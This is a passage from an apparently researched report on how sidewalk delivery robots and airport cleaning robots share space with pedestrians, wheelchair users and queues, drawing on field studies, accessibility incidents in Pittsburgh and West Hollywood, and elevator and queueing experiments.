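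*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) draws on more than 120 hours of fieldwork in two Seoul districts and uses the term "robot privilege" for the tacit expectation that people will yield to robots and not the other way around. The most telling evidence is the difference between how the robots responded to people and to other obstacles. One robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets who was absorbed in a smartphone, but silently detoured around a barking dog. Robots also silently detoured around signs, delivery boxes and other robots.

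This difference makes engineering sense, because a person, unlike a box, can respond to a horn. But the detours show that the robots could steer around an obstacle when they had the space, so at least some of the honking was probably a choice to have the person move instead of the robot. Company employees followed the robots with controllers and could change their route or speed, so the behavior Cheon and Shin saw may not have come entirely from software. "Consistently" is also the researchers' judgment, since neither paper gives a count of encounters.

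### Horns, voices and lights

A robot can use a turn indicator to show people where it is going, or a horn to get them to move. The recorded sentence in Seoul is more polite than a horn and includes a reason, but it is still a request to clear the path, and it doesn't specify which side. A shop owner who had stood in front of one of the robots also understood the horn as a request: "it wanted me to move".

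Cheon and Shin describe the robots' communication as one-way. If a human courier says "let me pass", the other person can answer that they are stuck, or point to a gap on the other side. Someone who can't comply with a robot's request has to hope that the robot eventually changes course or that an employee steps in. The robots also frequently stopped and honked during the crowded lunch hour, when people had the least room to step aside, and moved smoothly when the streets were quieter.

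The Starship robots in England have white lights at the front and red ones at the back, which make them easier to notice, but the people in the clips still had to guess what the robots would do next. At the shopping center, a light meaning "go ahead" might have helped the second pedestrian, but only if the robot had then waited. If it hadn't, the light would have been worse than no signal, because the pedestrian might have relied on it.

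Eyes on the front of a robot can mislead people into thinking it has noticed them. Passers-by in Seoul liked the eyes, but a building security guard who saw the robots every day said, "they can't see sideways. Corners are the problem."

No single signal reaches everybody, since blind pedestrians can't see a light and deaf pedestrians can't hear a voice. Robot designers have also tried to make a robot's movement easier to read, for example by having it follow a curve that shows early which way it is heading. Goffman described walkers doing something similar when they take a slight early step to one side. Turning early seems the most promising of these options for a sidewalk, because the robot both shows its direction and gives way, and the pedestrian doesn't have to follow an instruction. It works only if the robot detects the person soon enough and has room to move aside.

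### What cleaning robots in an airport miss

Detecting people is only part of the difficulty. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in a large European airport. A cleaning robot has to cover a whole floor, so it probably gets in people's way more than a delivery robot on its way to an address. But much like pedestrians on a street, the people around it are strangers who are busy with something else and never chose to deal with a robot.

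The robots mostly avoided collisions. Their troubles came from failing to take account of what people were doing.

In one clip, a robot stops directly in front of a couple and a mother with a child, two separate groups walking close together. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived. Everyone stops for a few seconds. Then the couple walks around one side of the robot and the mother and child around the other, just as the robot starts moving toward the mother and child. She pulls the child along to get past in time. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from research on self-driving cars that is unrelated to the halting problem in computing. When a machine stops, people can't tell whether it is yielding or stuck. If they guess that it is yielding, it may start moving just as they do.

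In another clip, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second of three people queueing at a café. The first person steps forward and the other two move back to make room. The robot stops and wiggles from side to side. The second person widens the gap further, but the robot turns and goes around the queue, and the third person has to get out of its way. The people had correctly worked out where the robot was heading, but the gap they made for it led only to the café counter.

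Travelers stood outside the toilets with their bags at their feet, waiting for companions. A robot went back and forth about a meter from the doors, then began to drive between a couple and their luggage. The couple snatched up their bags, and the robot finally stopped in front of a toilet door.

A planner given only the positions of obstacles would have trouble avoiding any of this. The simple cost function described earlier treats a gap between two people in a queue the same as an equally wide gap between two strangers walking apart. It also has no term for a suitcase that belongs to somebody, or for a person having just stepped back to let the robot through. Engineers could add such terms, but the software would then have to recognize queues, companions and luggage reliably, and work out what people are waiting for.

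Brown and colleagues chose their clips to bring out such troubles and say they weren't evaluating the robots. The robots came from a single airport, and nobody had designed them for social finesse. The airport's staff considered them a success, and the delays were short. Brown and colleagues accept that the robots were good enough in this sense, but reply that small frustrations add up and that many clumsy machines might disrupt a public place where a few cause little trouble. The cleaners also supplied some of the judgment the robots lacked. They preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter, and took over the controls when a robot got too close to people. Once, passengers came off a plane into an area that had been empty moments before, and a supervisor had to drive the robot out of the crowd.

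### How many people move

Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, counted reactions to Serve's robots in West Hollywood, California, but covered only 25 interactions:

- 11 pedestrians veered. Five moved less than a meter to the side, four moved 1 to 3 m, and two moved more than 3 m.
- 5 slowed down or stopped.
- 9 did not noticeably react.

Sixteen of the 25 pedestrians, or 64 percent, changed what they were doing. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 45 to 80 percent, even if these pedestrians were typical of the area. The result also depends on what counts as a change, since Marohn elsewhere describes 64 percent of the reactions as neutral, with no significant adjustment. People veered more on sidewalks less than 2 m wide and when a robot approached head-on. This is plausible, but splitting 25 people by sidewalk width leaves only a handful in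 each group. Marohn calls the study preliminary and asks for a larger one.

The tallies also record only what pedestrians did, not how often the robot slowed or turned as well, so they can't show who gave way to whom.

*How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which seven volunteers walked across a gymnasium while a robot crossed their path. The robot was 1.42 m tall, about twice the height of the delivery robots in Seoul. It moved at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking speed, and never slowed or turned. The researchers timed its start so that it reached the crossing point within about 0.6 seconds of the walker.

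The walkers let the robot go first in 139 of 243 trials. In 70 of those trials, they had been on course to pass first. No walker sped up to take the lead from the robot. Walkers generally kept a lead of about 0.8 m or more and gave up smaller ones.

When two people cross paths, both usually adjust, and the one who passes second adjusts more. Earlier experiments found that who will pass first can be predicted with 95 percent confidence when the two are still 2.5 m from crossing, before either has adjusted. Giving up a lead takes extra effort, so Vassallo and colleagues considered whether the volunteers did so because the robot seemed dangerous. It looked heavy enough to hurt them, and they had little experience of robots and didn't know how this one was controlled.

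If that explanation is right, people might become bolder as they get used to robots or learn that a particular model always brakes. But Cheon and Shin saw people giving way after robots had been around for more than a year, so familiarity may not change much. The experiment's seven volunteers, six of them men and most of them young, are too few to predict how the general public would react. The experiment also tested only a robot that never yields, and most delivery robots at least brake.

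### Why the robot's records can look clean

The gymnasium experiment also shows how a robot can cause a conflict and have no record of it. Throughout each trial, Vassallo and colleagues calculated how close the walker and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. In the 70 trials where the walker gave up the lead, the median forecast at the start was 0.29 m, but the median distance when they passed was 0.58 m. Both distances are measured from the middle of the walker's shoulders to the middle of the robot, which was over 0.4 m across, so passing at 0.29 m would probably have meant contact. The robot never changed course, so the walker made all the adjustments needed to prevent a collision.

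If the robot had logged its own driving, the log would have shown a straight run at constant speed, with no braking or contact, and a person passing 0.58 m away. An engineer searching the log for hard stops and collisions would find none.

The same can happen on a street. If a pedestrian notices a robot 10 m ahead and moves to the edge of the sidewalk, they are no longer in its way when the planner looks for a path. The planner then doesn't have to choose between squeezing past and waiting, so even a very low penalty for coming close to people causes no visible trouble. A company that adjusted this penalty by looking at recorded conflicts could wrongly credit its robots for avoiding conflicts that pedestrians had prevented by moving aside.

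Someone judging the robot by its log can also give it undeserved credit. In the clip where the robot turned aside after the pedestrian had passed, a record of its movements might show braking followed by a successful avoidance maneuver.

A better record would compare the passing distance forecast when the robot first detects a person with the actual distance, and then work out how much the robot and the person each changed course or speed. Robots that predict pedestrians' paths already have much of the necessary data. But this method would miss anyone who moved before the robot detected them, and it would sometimes count people who were going to turn anyway. Near-miss measures based on how closely one traveler follows another through the same spot also leave out people who give way early, because no near miss occurs.

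### Courtesy or a burden

People often step aside for strollers, hand carts and delivery trolleys, usually out of good manners. Stepping aside for a robot therefore does not by itself show that the robot is imposing on them. One way to judge is to ask whether the bystander would have done the same for a person pushing a cart of the same size.

The restaurant worker probably would have pulled in the trolley for a cart too. Reeves and colleagues filmed two pedestrians on a narrow pavement who saw a robot coming, got into single file and squeezed between a post and the road. They probably would have made way for a cart too, as people do for a stroller without thinking much about it.

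Other encounters fail this test. Three people walking together on a wide pavement had to curve around a robot that drove straight at them. According to older sociological work on walking, cited by Reeves and colleagues, a lone walker is expected to go around people who are together. The person with the stroller also gave way to a robot, though most people would have given way to them. Another pedestrian reacted out of necessity rather than courtesy when the robot they were walking behind braked so suddenly, for no visible reason, that they had to throw out an arm to keep their balance.

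Courtesy between pedestrians also tends to even out. Someone pushing a cart can hurry through the gap, say thank you, and step aside for somebody else further on. If the robots rarely return the favor, as Cheon and Shin report, pedestrians keep giving up small amounts of time and space, and the delivery company benefits. Each act may still be ordinary politeness, but together they are a burden, though a light one for most people.

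Giving way to robots burdens some people more than others. A commuter who sidesteps one robot loses about a second. In Seoul's business district, all six pick-up points lay across a crossroads from where the robots set out, so somebody working at that crossing would have met them repeatedly. One cargo driver told Cheon and Shin about moving a cart out of the way when two robots came together at lunchtime.

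The people who worked on these streets generally did not resent the robots. Some called them *giteukhada*, a Korean word that roughly means "admirable" and combines respect for competence with affection for the effort. Their reaction is evidence against assuming that people are harmed whenever they step aside for a robot. But only a few robots were on these streets at a time, and people might be less patient with 50.

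Some pedestrians may also be unable to offer a robot the courtesy of giving way. Most people can easily step aside, whatever right of way the law gives them, but a wheelchair user may have nowhere to go, even if the robot sounds a horn or plays a polite recording.

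## Stopping in the way of people who cannot go around

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street through the University of Pittsburgh's campus. Starship was testing about 25 delivery robots in the area and had just started running them without a human handler. One had stopped on the curb ramp on the far side, the short slope Ackerman needed to get out of the road.

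*Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) includes her account of what happened next. She had been waiting behind other people and saw the robot only once she was in the street. She expected it to move before she reached it, but it stayed perhaps three inches from the edge while the walk signal ran out. In her panic, she didn't think of the other ramp around the corner and drove up the raised side of the one in front of her, which jolted her painfully and could easily have left her stuck. When she looked back, the robot still hadn't moved.

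The university paused the tests less than two hours after Ackerman posted about the robot on Twitter, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The next morning, Starship's spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, apologized. He said that the robots should wait behind the ramp and that the company's map had an error at that intersection. That evening, after reviewing the robot's video, Starship issued a second statement, which Moss reported in *Food robot testing has resumed*. It left out the apology and said the company was glad that Ackerman had been able to "travel past the robot without stopping".

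Both accounts could be largely true. A wheelchair that swerves up the side of a ramp keeps moving, so a video of it might not show a stop or a collision. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that Ackerman stood by the word "trapped". She had used it because she had to change her path, which put her at risk of getting stuck in front of traffic.

Testing resumed that Friday, with people supervising the robots again. Starship had changed its map to leave more room at the intersection and said it would review others on campus. The change was sensible, but other wheelchair users had similar trouble. On the same Monday, Heather Tomko found a robot in the middle of a sidewalk and couldn't pass it on either side. It wasn't on a curb ramp, so remapping one intersection would not have moved it. Martines (2019) reports in *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland, Pa., Sidewalks* that Alisa Grishman, who founded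 a local accessibility group, once waited behind a robot on a ramp for three cycles of the traffic light.

City officials were worried about wheelchair users and blind people, so they required Starship to meet with a local accessibility program before they issued permits. Starship also said it had tested its robots with British disability organizations. Those consultations evidently didn't settle where a robot should wait.

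### Why stopping was the hazard

Engineers make stopping the default because a stationary robot can't run into anyone. This works well when other people can go around the robot. But a person in the street who needs the ramp can't wait for a remote operator, because the traffic light is about to change. In Pittsburgh, the stopped robot kept Ackerman in the street, where cars could have hit her.

The simple cost function described earlier would not have penalized this, because it has no term for blocking somebody's only way out of the road. To handle the situation properly, it would need a penalty for blocking a route, and the penalty would have to depend on who needs the route and what else they could do.

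A simpler solution is to mark every curb ramp on the map as a place where the robot must not wait. The software then doesn't have to recognize a wheelchair, or even detect that anyone is coming. Starship corrected its map in roughly this way. Marking the ramps wouldn't help if a robot broke down on one or a crowd held it there. The robot should therefore also check that it can get clear of the far ramp before it starts to cross, as drivers are supposed to do before entering a busy junction.

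If the robot waits directly behind the ramp, a wheelchair user can get off the road but may have no room to turn. Ackerman doubted there was any good place for it to wait. On a wide corner it could probably stand well to one side, but on a narrow one it might have to hold back until everyone coming the other way had crossed, and miss one or two crossing signals.

Stopping can also leave each side waiting for the other. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, describes a robot that stopped about a foot from the nose of her guide dog, Mylo. She hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed, and the dog eventually sat down. The software may well have treated the stop as giving way, but Girma had to work out how to get around an object that neither she nor her dog had learned to deal with.

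### How much room a robot leaves

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, give the dimensions of a Starship robot as 55.4 by 56.9 by 67.8 cm, so it is at least 0.55 m wide. On a sidewalk 1.22 m (48 inches) wide, the space left beside it is:

1.22 − 0.55 = 0.67 m

A wheelchair occupies about 0.76 m (30 inches), so it can't get past, even if the robot stands right against one edge.

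US accessibility standards set minimum widths above 0.76 m because a moving wheelchair needs some margin. The 2010 standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) require a clear width of 36 inches (0.915 m) along an accessible route. The route may narrow to 32 inches (0.815 m) for at most 24 inches (0.61 m). A Starship robot is slightly longer than that, so 0.915 m is the fairer minimum for the space beside it. In 2023 the US Access Board, a federal agency, published guidelines for public sidewalks with a minimum clear width of 48 inches, the same 1.22 m as in the example. They become binding only where another federal body adopts them. Both documents are a good guide to how much space people need, but they mainly concern how sidewalks are built, so a robot that narrows one for a minute doesn't necessarily violate them.

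| Sidewalk width | Gap if the robot is against one edge | Gap on each side if it is in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 m (48 in) | 0.67 m | 0.34 m |
| 1.52 m (60 in) | 0.97 m | 0.49 m |
| 1.83 m (72 in) | 1.28 m | 0.64 m |
| 2.44 m (96 in) | 1.89 m | 0.95 m |

To leave 0.915 m clear, a robot needs a sidewalk about 1.47 m wide if it stops at the edge and 2.38 m wide if it stops in the middle. Where it stops therefore matters about as much as the width of the sidewalk. Tomko's robot was in the middle. The path that earns the most reward in SocialNav, the learned navigation system described earlier, also runs down the middle, which suggests that a robot trained that way should at least pull over before it stops.

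These widths are for an empty sidewalk. A pole, a tree or a rubbish bin reduces the usable width, and the robot may have stopped because of one of them.

Smaller robots help only a little. The Kiwibot, a delivery robot about 0.45 m wide, leaves 0.77 m on the narrowest sidewalk in the table, a centimeter more than the width of the wheelchair. FedEx's larger Roxo, at 0.71 m, leaves 0.51 m. A curb ramp built to the ADA minimum is 0.915 m wide between its sloping sides, so even a Kiwibot stopped anywhere on it would leave less than half a meter and block the wheelchair.

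David Rodriguez, a co-founder of Robot.com, as Kiwibot's maker is now called, says that robots shouldn't use a sidewalk too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair user. But he declined to give a minimum width, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. Without that number, a city can't check whether the company follows its own rule. To keep 0.915 m clear, the 45 cm robot would have to stay off any sidewalk narrower than about 1.37 m.

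### A gentler trial in Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh's transport department ran a trial of Kiwibots in the second half of 2021. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg and colleagues observed the robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and interviewed eight passers-by for up to ten minutes each. The observers sat at café tables or walked through the neighborhood, but didn't follow the robots, so that people wouldn't associate them with the machines.

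The conditions were easy. No more than three robots ran at once, many of the routes had wide or quiet sidewalks, and Kiwibot kept the robots in during heavy rain and snow. Residents placed only nine orders, so the company sent robots on another 1,400 simulated deliveries with no cargo.

The obstructions that Weinberg and colleagues describe often began with people or animals reacting to a robot:

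- A robot stopped for a mother and four children, who gathered around it for more than a minute and took up much of the sidewalk.
- Two small dogs barked and lunged at a robot. Their owner stepped into the street to get them away from it, and a cyclist had to swerve.
- A robot came to a vacuum hose lying across the sidewalk and repeatedly turned back and tried again, until a worker lifted the hose.

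The team saw no collisions or near misses, though the trial's incident records include a collision between a robot and a seated café customer.

Residents mostly wondered what the robots were for. A woman at a bus stop thought they seemed an expensive way to deliver pizza, and one of her companions asked who owned them. A construction worker who had watched a robot go up and down the street all day complained that it hadn't made a single delivery. The complaint was probably correct, since more than 99 percent of the deliveries were simulated. Pedestrians were therefore nearly always making room for an empty robot, whereas people who step aside for a courier can assume that somebody is waiting for the food.

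One interviewee, who used a wheelchair, had stopped partway through a crosswalk to watch a robot coming from the other end. She rated the robots five out of five for safety because they stop for people and don't move again until the way is clear. Ackerman had met much the same behavior in the same city two years earlier. Their experiences probably differed because this woman had the width of a crosswalk to pass in and the robot wasn't on the ramp she needed.

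She was an exception, since the team rarely saw anyone with a wheelchair or cane near a robot. The team also did no research directly with disabled people, so the absence of near misses is only weak evidence that they are safe around the robots. Members of the local task force on disabilities told city officials at public meetings that a one-hour limit for moving a scooter off the sidewalk was far too long, and the same limit would be too long for a robot blocking someone's way.

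### What disabled people and companies wanted

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 24 people about shared bikes, scooters and delivery robots, focusing on Seattle and Pittsburgh. They spoke to disabled residents, activists, city officials, workers who charge and repair the vehicles, and company staff. The study describes the company staff only as working in "micromobility", which covers all these vehicles, so they may not have worked on robots. Ackerman is one of the study's authors, so it isn't an independent check on her account.

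A Seattle wheelchair user, called Lydia in the study, had an experience much like Ackerman's. At about 11 p.m., she saw a cyclist leave a shared bike on the ramp across the street and walk off. To reach another ramp, she had to steer through the part of the road where cars had a green light. She later learned that she could ask the police on her employer's campus to remove badly parked bikes there, but she didn't want to wait half an hour or more to get into a building.

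The disabled interviewees wanted companies and cities to plan for them before a launch. Company staff tended to see making the vehicle work as their responsibility and fitting it into the street as somebody else's. One engineer said, "It's my job to make things work." A policy strategist thought cities should do more of the educating and enforcing, and argued that if companies waited for adequate infrastructure, cities would never build it. She may be right about cities, but in the meantime people like Lydia have to deal with robots blocking their way.

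Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and eight people who make or study robots, half from industry and half from universities. They then held four workshops, each pairing a disabled participant with a roboticist. The interviews were video calls that relied on pictures and videos, so many answers concern imagined encounters. The industry participants also worked on various kinds of robots, including home and cleaning robots.

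All 15 disabled participants worried about losing sidewalk space. Five said that if a robot didn't make way, they might back up and leave the sidewalk, and three mentioned moving onto grass or uneven ground. One of them said a wheelchair could sink into wet grass. Nine wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or coming close. Several also wanted a button or voice command to make a robot leave the sidewalk, and two asked for a direct line to its operator.

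Three participants pointed out that a robot that stops to let people by might stop exactly where a wheelchair user is heading. Changing direction in a manual wheelchair takes effort and careful steering.

Participants did not agree on a best design. Small robots seemed less frightening and took up less room, but were easier to overlook from a wheelchair. Voice control was popular because it leaves the hands free, though one participant feared a robot would misunderstand people's accents.

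The roboticists all agreed that companies should involve disabled people early, and those from industry explained why this often doesn't happen. One engineer's company started with tasks it expected to have high impact for little effort, and measured impact by the number of people affected. By that measure, a robot that slightly annoys a thousand walkers is a bigger problem than one that strands a single wheelchair user in the road. A product manager said many startups think they would run out of money before finishing a robot if they did the accessibility work properly.

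The two groups were closer on what a robot should do. The roboticists suggested that it keep a set distance from people and choose a new path when it detects someone approaching a curb ramp. Some of the sharper disagreements came up in the workshops. One cane user wanted a cargo robot that could raise and lower itself, because bending or stretching puts her off balance. The researcher working with her worried that a robot changing shape might frighten older people. The cane user insisted, and the feature stayed in the design.

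### The collision in West Hollywood

In the best-known recent encounter, a Serve robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025. The robot did try to give way, but Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), which carries a Los Angeles Times report, says that the robot braked suddenly as Chaney sped up to get around it, and his scooter ran into it. Chaney's video had more than 26 million views within two weeks.

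Serve said its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then stopped because it detected somebody very close, which the company called its "fail-safe state". Serve expressed regret and said it would make improvements.

A robot and a pedestrian can get caught in the same shuffle as two walkers who keep stepping the same way. If the software predicts that a person will pass on the robot's left, the robot moves right. If the person has meanwhile decided to pass on the right, the robot is now in front of them, and its next prediction may be wrong too. Two walkers usually end the shuffle when one stands still and lets the other choose a side.

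The robot also ended the encounter by standing still, but it stopped much too late. A rule that stops the robot when a person is very close takes effect when that person has the least room to react. At a normal walking speed of 1.3 m/s, someone who takes a second to respond covers 1.3 m before starting to brake, and a scooter that is speeding up goes further. Stopping at the first sign of confusion, near the edge of the sidewalk, would have been safer. Neither Serve's statement nor the report says whether the company's improvements included this.

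Chaney said the robot backed into him after the impact, according to KABC's *Delivery robot hits man on mobility scooter in West Hollywood* (2025). Particle.news's summary, *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, reports that Serve denied the robot had reversed but promised to set up an accessibility council, which Chaney had asked for.

Chaney then received death threats, and online commenters accused him of staging the collision for money, though he said he wasn't trying to sue anyone. Ackerman had also faced abuse in 2019 and felt unsafe walking around her campus. Abuse like this gives people who see it a reason not to speak up when a robot blocks a ramp.

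Two legal disputes that surfaced in July 2026 concern injuries, so neither would settle whether a robot may block a route that a wheelchair user needs. A woman in Tempe, Arizona, sued Starship, alleging that a robot knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) also mentions a New Jersey man who planned to sue over a collision between a robot and his bike.

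### Better sidewalks and deliveries

Delivery robots need curb ramps and smooth pavement too, so their owners have some reason to want better sidewalks. Serve Robotics points out in *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone* that ramps built for wheelchair users now also help people with strollers, travelers with luggage, and delivery robots. In Venice, Los Angeles, Coco found that missing ramps had turned some blocks of a busy shopping street into "islands" for both wheelchairs and robots. The company told the local council office where three new ramps would connect the area, and the city added them.

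This is the best example of robots making a place more accessible, and it partly supports the policy strategist's claim that new vehicles can prompt cities to act. But Next City presents it as an exception. In 2025, Robot.com recorded about 35,000 data points on sidewalk conditions, including dips and raised slabs, while mapping sidewalks in Washington, D.C., and neighboring Arlington. So far, cities don't appear to be using such data to make repairs. Recording more defects doesn't solve the shortage of repair money that cities had before the robots arrived.

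The data may also miss the worst sidewalks. During the 2021 trial in Pittsburgh, much of one neighborhood, Garfield, was too difficult for Kiwibot's mapping robots because its sidewalks were cracked, missing or obstructed. A company will send its robots where they can drive, so their regular trips will produce the most detail about sidewalks that are already fairly good. A city could correct for this by counting the areas that robots avoid as part of the findings.

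Some of the information robots collect can help pedestrians without any construction. Coco reports obstacles its robots encounter, such as badly parked scooters, to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The service began in Helsinki and now covers four US cities, and users can mark an obstacle as gone. These reports might help a blind pedestrian avoid hitting a scooter, but a robot that stops in their path is also an obstacle.

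West Hollywood has taken a more direct approach. Serve and Coco each pay the city $4 per robot per day from their advertising revenue, plus annual fees and penalties for blocking access. The money goes into a fund for accessibility improvements. A city report estimated that the fund would receive $40,000 to $80,000 a year, a modest sum for a city's sidewalks.

The deliveries could benefit people, especially those who find it hard to get to a shop. Han and colleagues report that 12 of their 15 disabled participants were interested in using delivery robots, even though all 15 worried about sharing the sidewalk with them. One workshop participant, a power wheelchair user with limited use of her hands, said she felt awkward about inconveniencing people when she needed help with groceries, and wouldn't mind if a robot took three times as long.

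People who are interested in robot delivery may not be able to use it. Tomko told The Pitt News that she wouldn't be able to use Starship's robots because they are too low for her to reach. Lifting an order out of a knee-high box is also hard for anyone who can't bend safely. A human courier can hand over the bag at the door.

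## Waiting, queueing and many robots in one place

A delivery robot spends part of its day waiting for food outside restaurants, for the light to change at crossings, and for the next order at its station. People waiting for the same thing often form a queue, and they expect newcomers to respect it.

### What a queue requires

To join a queue, a newcomer has to notice it, find its end, and stand close enough to seem in line without crowding the person in front. If the newcomer stands too far back, the next arrival may step into the gap. A newcomer also has to know the exceptions to waiting in order. People usually let somebody who stepped out for a forgotten item return to their place, and they may wave a person who can't stand for long to the front.

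A robot's sensors can measure where people are and how far apart they stand, and its software can estimate which way they face. The robot has to infer what they are doing. Three people a meter apart who face the same way might be queueing or watching a street musician. Exceptions to the norms of queueing are the hardest to infer, because they often depend on something that happened before the robot arrived.

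People manage most queueing at a glance. Brown and colleagues, whose airport cleaning robot drove into a café queue, point out that people can tell from others' positions in a line whose turn is next and where to join. Those positions also explain why strangers are standing so close together.

### Robots that stand in line

Engineers have worked on robot queueing for decades. In 1995, a team at Carnegie Mellon University built Xavier, a waist-high cylinder about two feet across with a pair of cameras. One of its tasks was to stand in line at the coffee shop in its building and order a coffee, according to The Independent's *The science of queuing*. Nakauchi and Simmons (2002) published the work as *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*. Sending a robot to a particular coffee counter removes some of the guesswork, because there is likely to be a line there.

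A robot with a traditional planner tends to cut in line, because the free floor nearest the counter is often a gap near the front. In a test described in *Socially-Aware Navigation* (2019), a traditional planner sent the robot between the first two people waiting at a desk, while a planner with added social goals sent it to the end of the line.

In *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024) trained a neural network to draw a U-shaped wall around the people in line on the planner's map, open only at the tail. The only route to the counter is then a corridor so narrow that the robot has to wait behind the last person. The training examples varied the number of people, their spacing and their distance from the line's center. This is a neat solution because the planner needs no concept of a queue, but it works only if the network draws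 the wall around the right people.

*Where Should I Join?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that must work out for itself who is in a queue. Given an instruction such as "Join the queue at the coffee stall", the software proposes many possible groups among the people in view, scores each against the instruction, and picks the best match. It then predicts where the robot should stand. For a queue, the researchers counted a position as valid if it was 0.5 to 1.2 m from the last person and the robot faced within 30 degrees of the queue's direction.

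In 42 recorded scenes of queues, conversations and audiences, about 90 percent of the system's answers were valid. This rose to about 95 percent when the researchers specified who belonged to the group. Mistakes about membership mattered most in queues, because the right place to stand depends entirely on who is last. In one scene, a customer had left twice the usual gap, and the software could wrongly exclude such a person from the queue.

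Fang and colleagues also ran ten queue trials with a four-legged robot, which succeeded in eight. In half of these trials, another person joined the line while the robot was on its way, so it had to move its goal back. The software moved the goal only after it detected the new person in three consecutive camera frames, which kept it from reacting to everyone who walked by.

These results are encouraging, but the robot's instruction already included the fact that there was a queue and roughly where it was. A delivery robot passing a bakery doesn't have this information. It rarely needs to join a line, but it must recognize one to avoid driving through it.

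### Taking turns at an elevator

Much of the research on robots taking turns with people concerns elevators, where it is usually clear who arrived first and who got in first. Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators*, watched how people share elevators and concluded that copying them completely has limits. They instead proposed "machine-like" behavior, in which the robot does its job without disrupting people's routines. Gallo, Bioche and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Integration of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors*, tested such behavior in person, with a hidden operator controlling the robot, but the right balance between human-like and machine-like behavior was still hard to determine.

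Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots Waiting for the Elevator* that people show what they intend to do by where they stand. A robot parked in front of the elevator doors looks as if it is about to get in, even if it is programmed to let everyone else go first.

*Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of boarding an elevator. Thirty people, most of them in their twenties, waited at an elevator with a Neubie, a delivery robot in commercial use in South Korea. The researchers told them the elevator could carry only one person or one robot at a time. The participants then rated how fast the wait felt in each encounter on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning faster.

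| What the robot did | Speed of the wait | Sociability | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived second and boarded first | 3.07 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Arrived first and let the person board | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.20 |
| Arrived second and let the person board | 5.51 | 5.00 | 5.31 |

People clearly disliked the robot cutting in, but their responses to the other two behaviors did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Kim and colleagues conclude that bystanders want a robot to respect the order of arrival but don't need it to defer to them. The experiment doesn't quite support the claim about deference, because the person boarded first in both of the conditions that people liked. No robot ever arrived first and took its turn, so we don't know whether people would accept that.

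*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think that whether people accept a robot going first depends on what they expect. In the online study, 335 people saw an animated humanoid delivery robot at an elevator too small to share. They accepted the robot less when it got in first or gave a command. However, most of those who had read beforehand that the robot would be assertive accepted it when it asked politely and then went first. Pedestrians get no such briefing, and participants gave up very little by letting an animated robot go first.

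Kim and colleagues also had the same 30 people play the customer. They ordered something by app, then watched either a 35-second clip of the robot at the elevator or only a progress display. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between a robot that cut in and one that waited, but the wait felt longest with only the progress display. A company might therefore lose little goodwill by programming its robots to wait their turn and showing customers why the robot has stopped. But every clip was the same length, so nobody experienced the extra delay that waiting its turn would cause.

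### Outside the restaurant

Delivery robots often wait on the sidewalk where there is no human queue. They are common in some Chicago neighborhoods, including Lincoln Park, especially at dinner time. In *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, Jordan (2025) quotes Ethan Venzon, who said several robots at a time had waited outside a restaurant in Lincoln Park. "It takes up a lot of the sidewalk," he said. Caity Collins, who works at The Pasta Bowl, a restaurant in the same neighborhood, complained that a robot had driven into the back of her leg.

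Vignesh Ram of Serve Robotics responded to such criticism by saying that a robot carries one three-thousandth of a car's kinetic energy. This is relevant to Collins's leg but not to Venzon's complaint. A parked robot has no kinetic energy but still takes up room on the sidewalk, whereas a delivery car usually waits on the road.

Robots gather outside restaurants for much the same reason that human couriers do. In queueing theory, Little's law gives the average number waiting:

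average number waiting = arrivals per minute × minutes each one waits

If 12 robots an hour come to a restaurant and each waits 10 minutes for its order, an average of two will be standing outside. If the kitchen falls behind and the wait doubles, the average rises to four, even though the robots behave no differently. If the robots arrive at random, four or more will be there about 14 percent of the time even when the average is two.

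The company can reduce the number of waiting robots by sending each one later, so that it arrives just as the food is ready. But the food gets cold if the robot is late, so the company has some reason to send it early and let it wait on the sidewalk. The company could also have the robots wait around the corner and call them to the door one at a time. Both changes would be made in the dispatch software, which decides which robot goes where and when. A robot's own planner can choose a considerate place to stand, but it can't speed up the kitchen or stop the next robot from arriving.

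### The cluster in Lincoln Park

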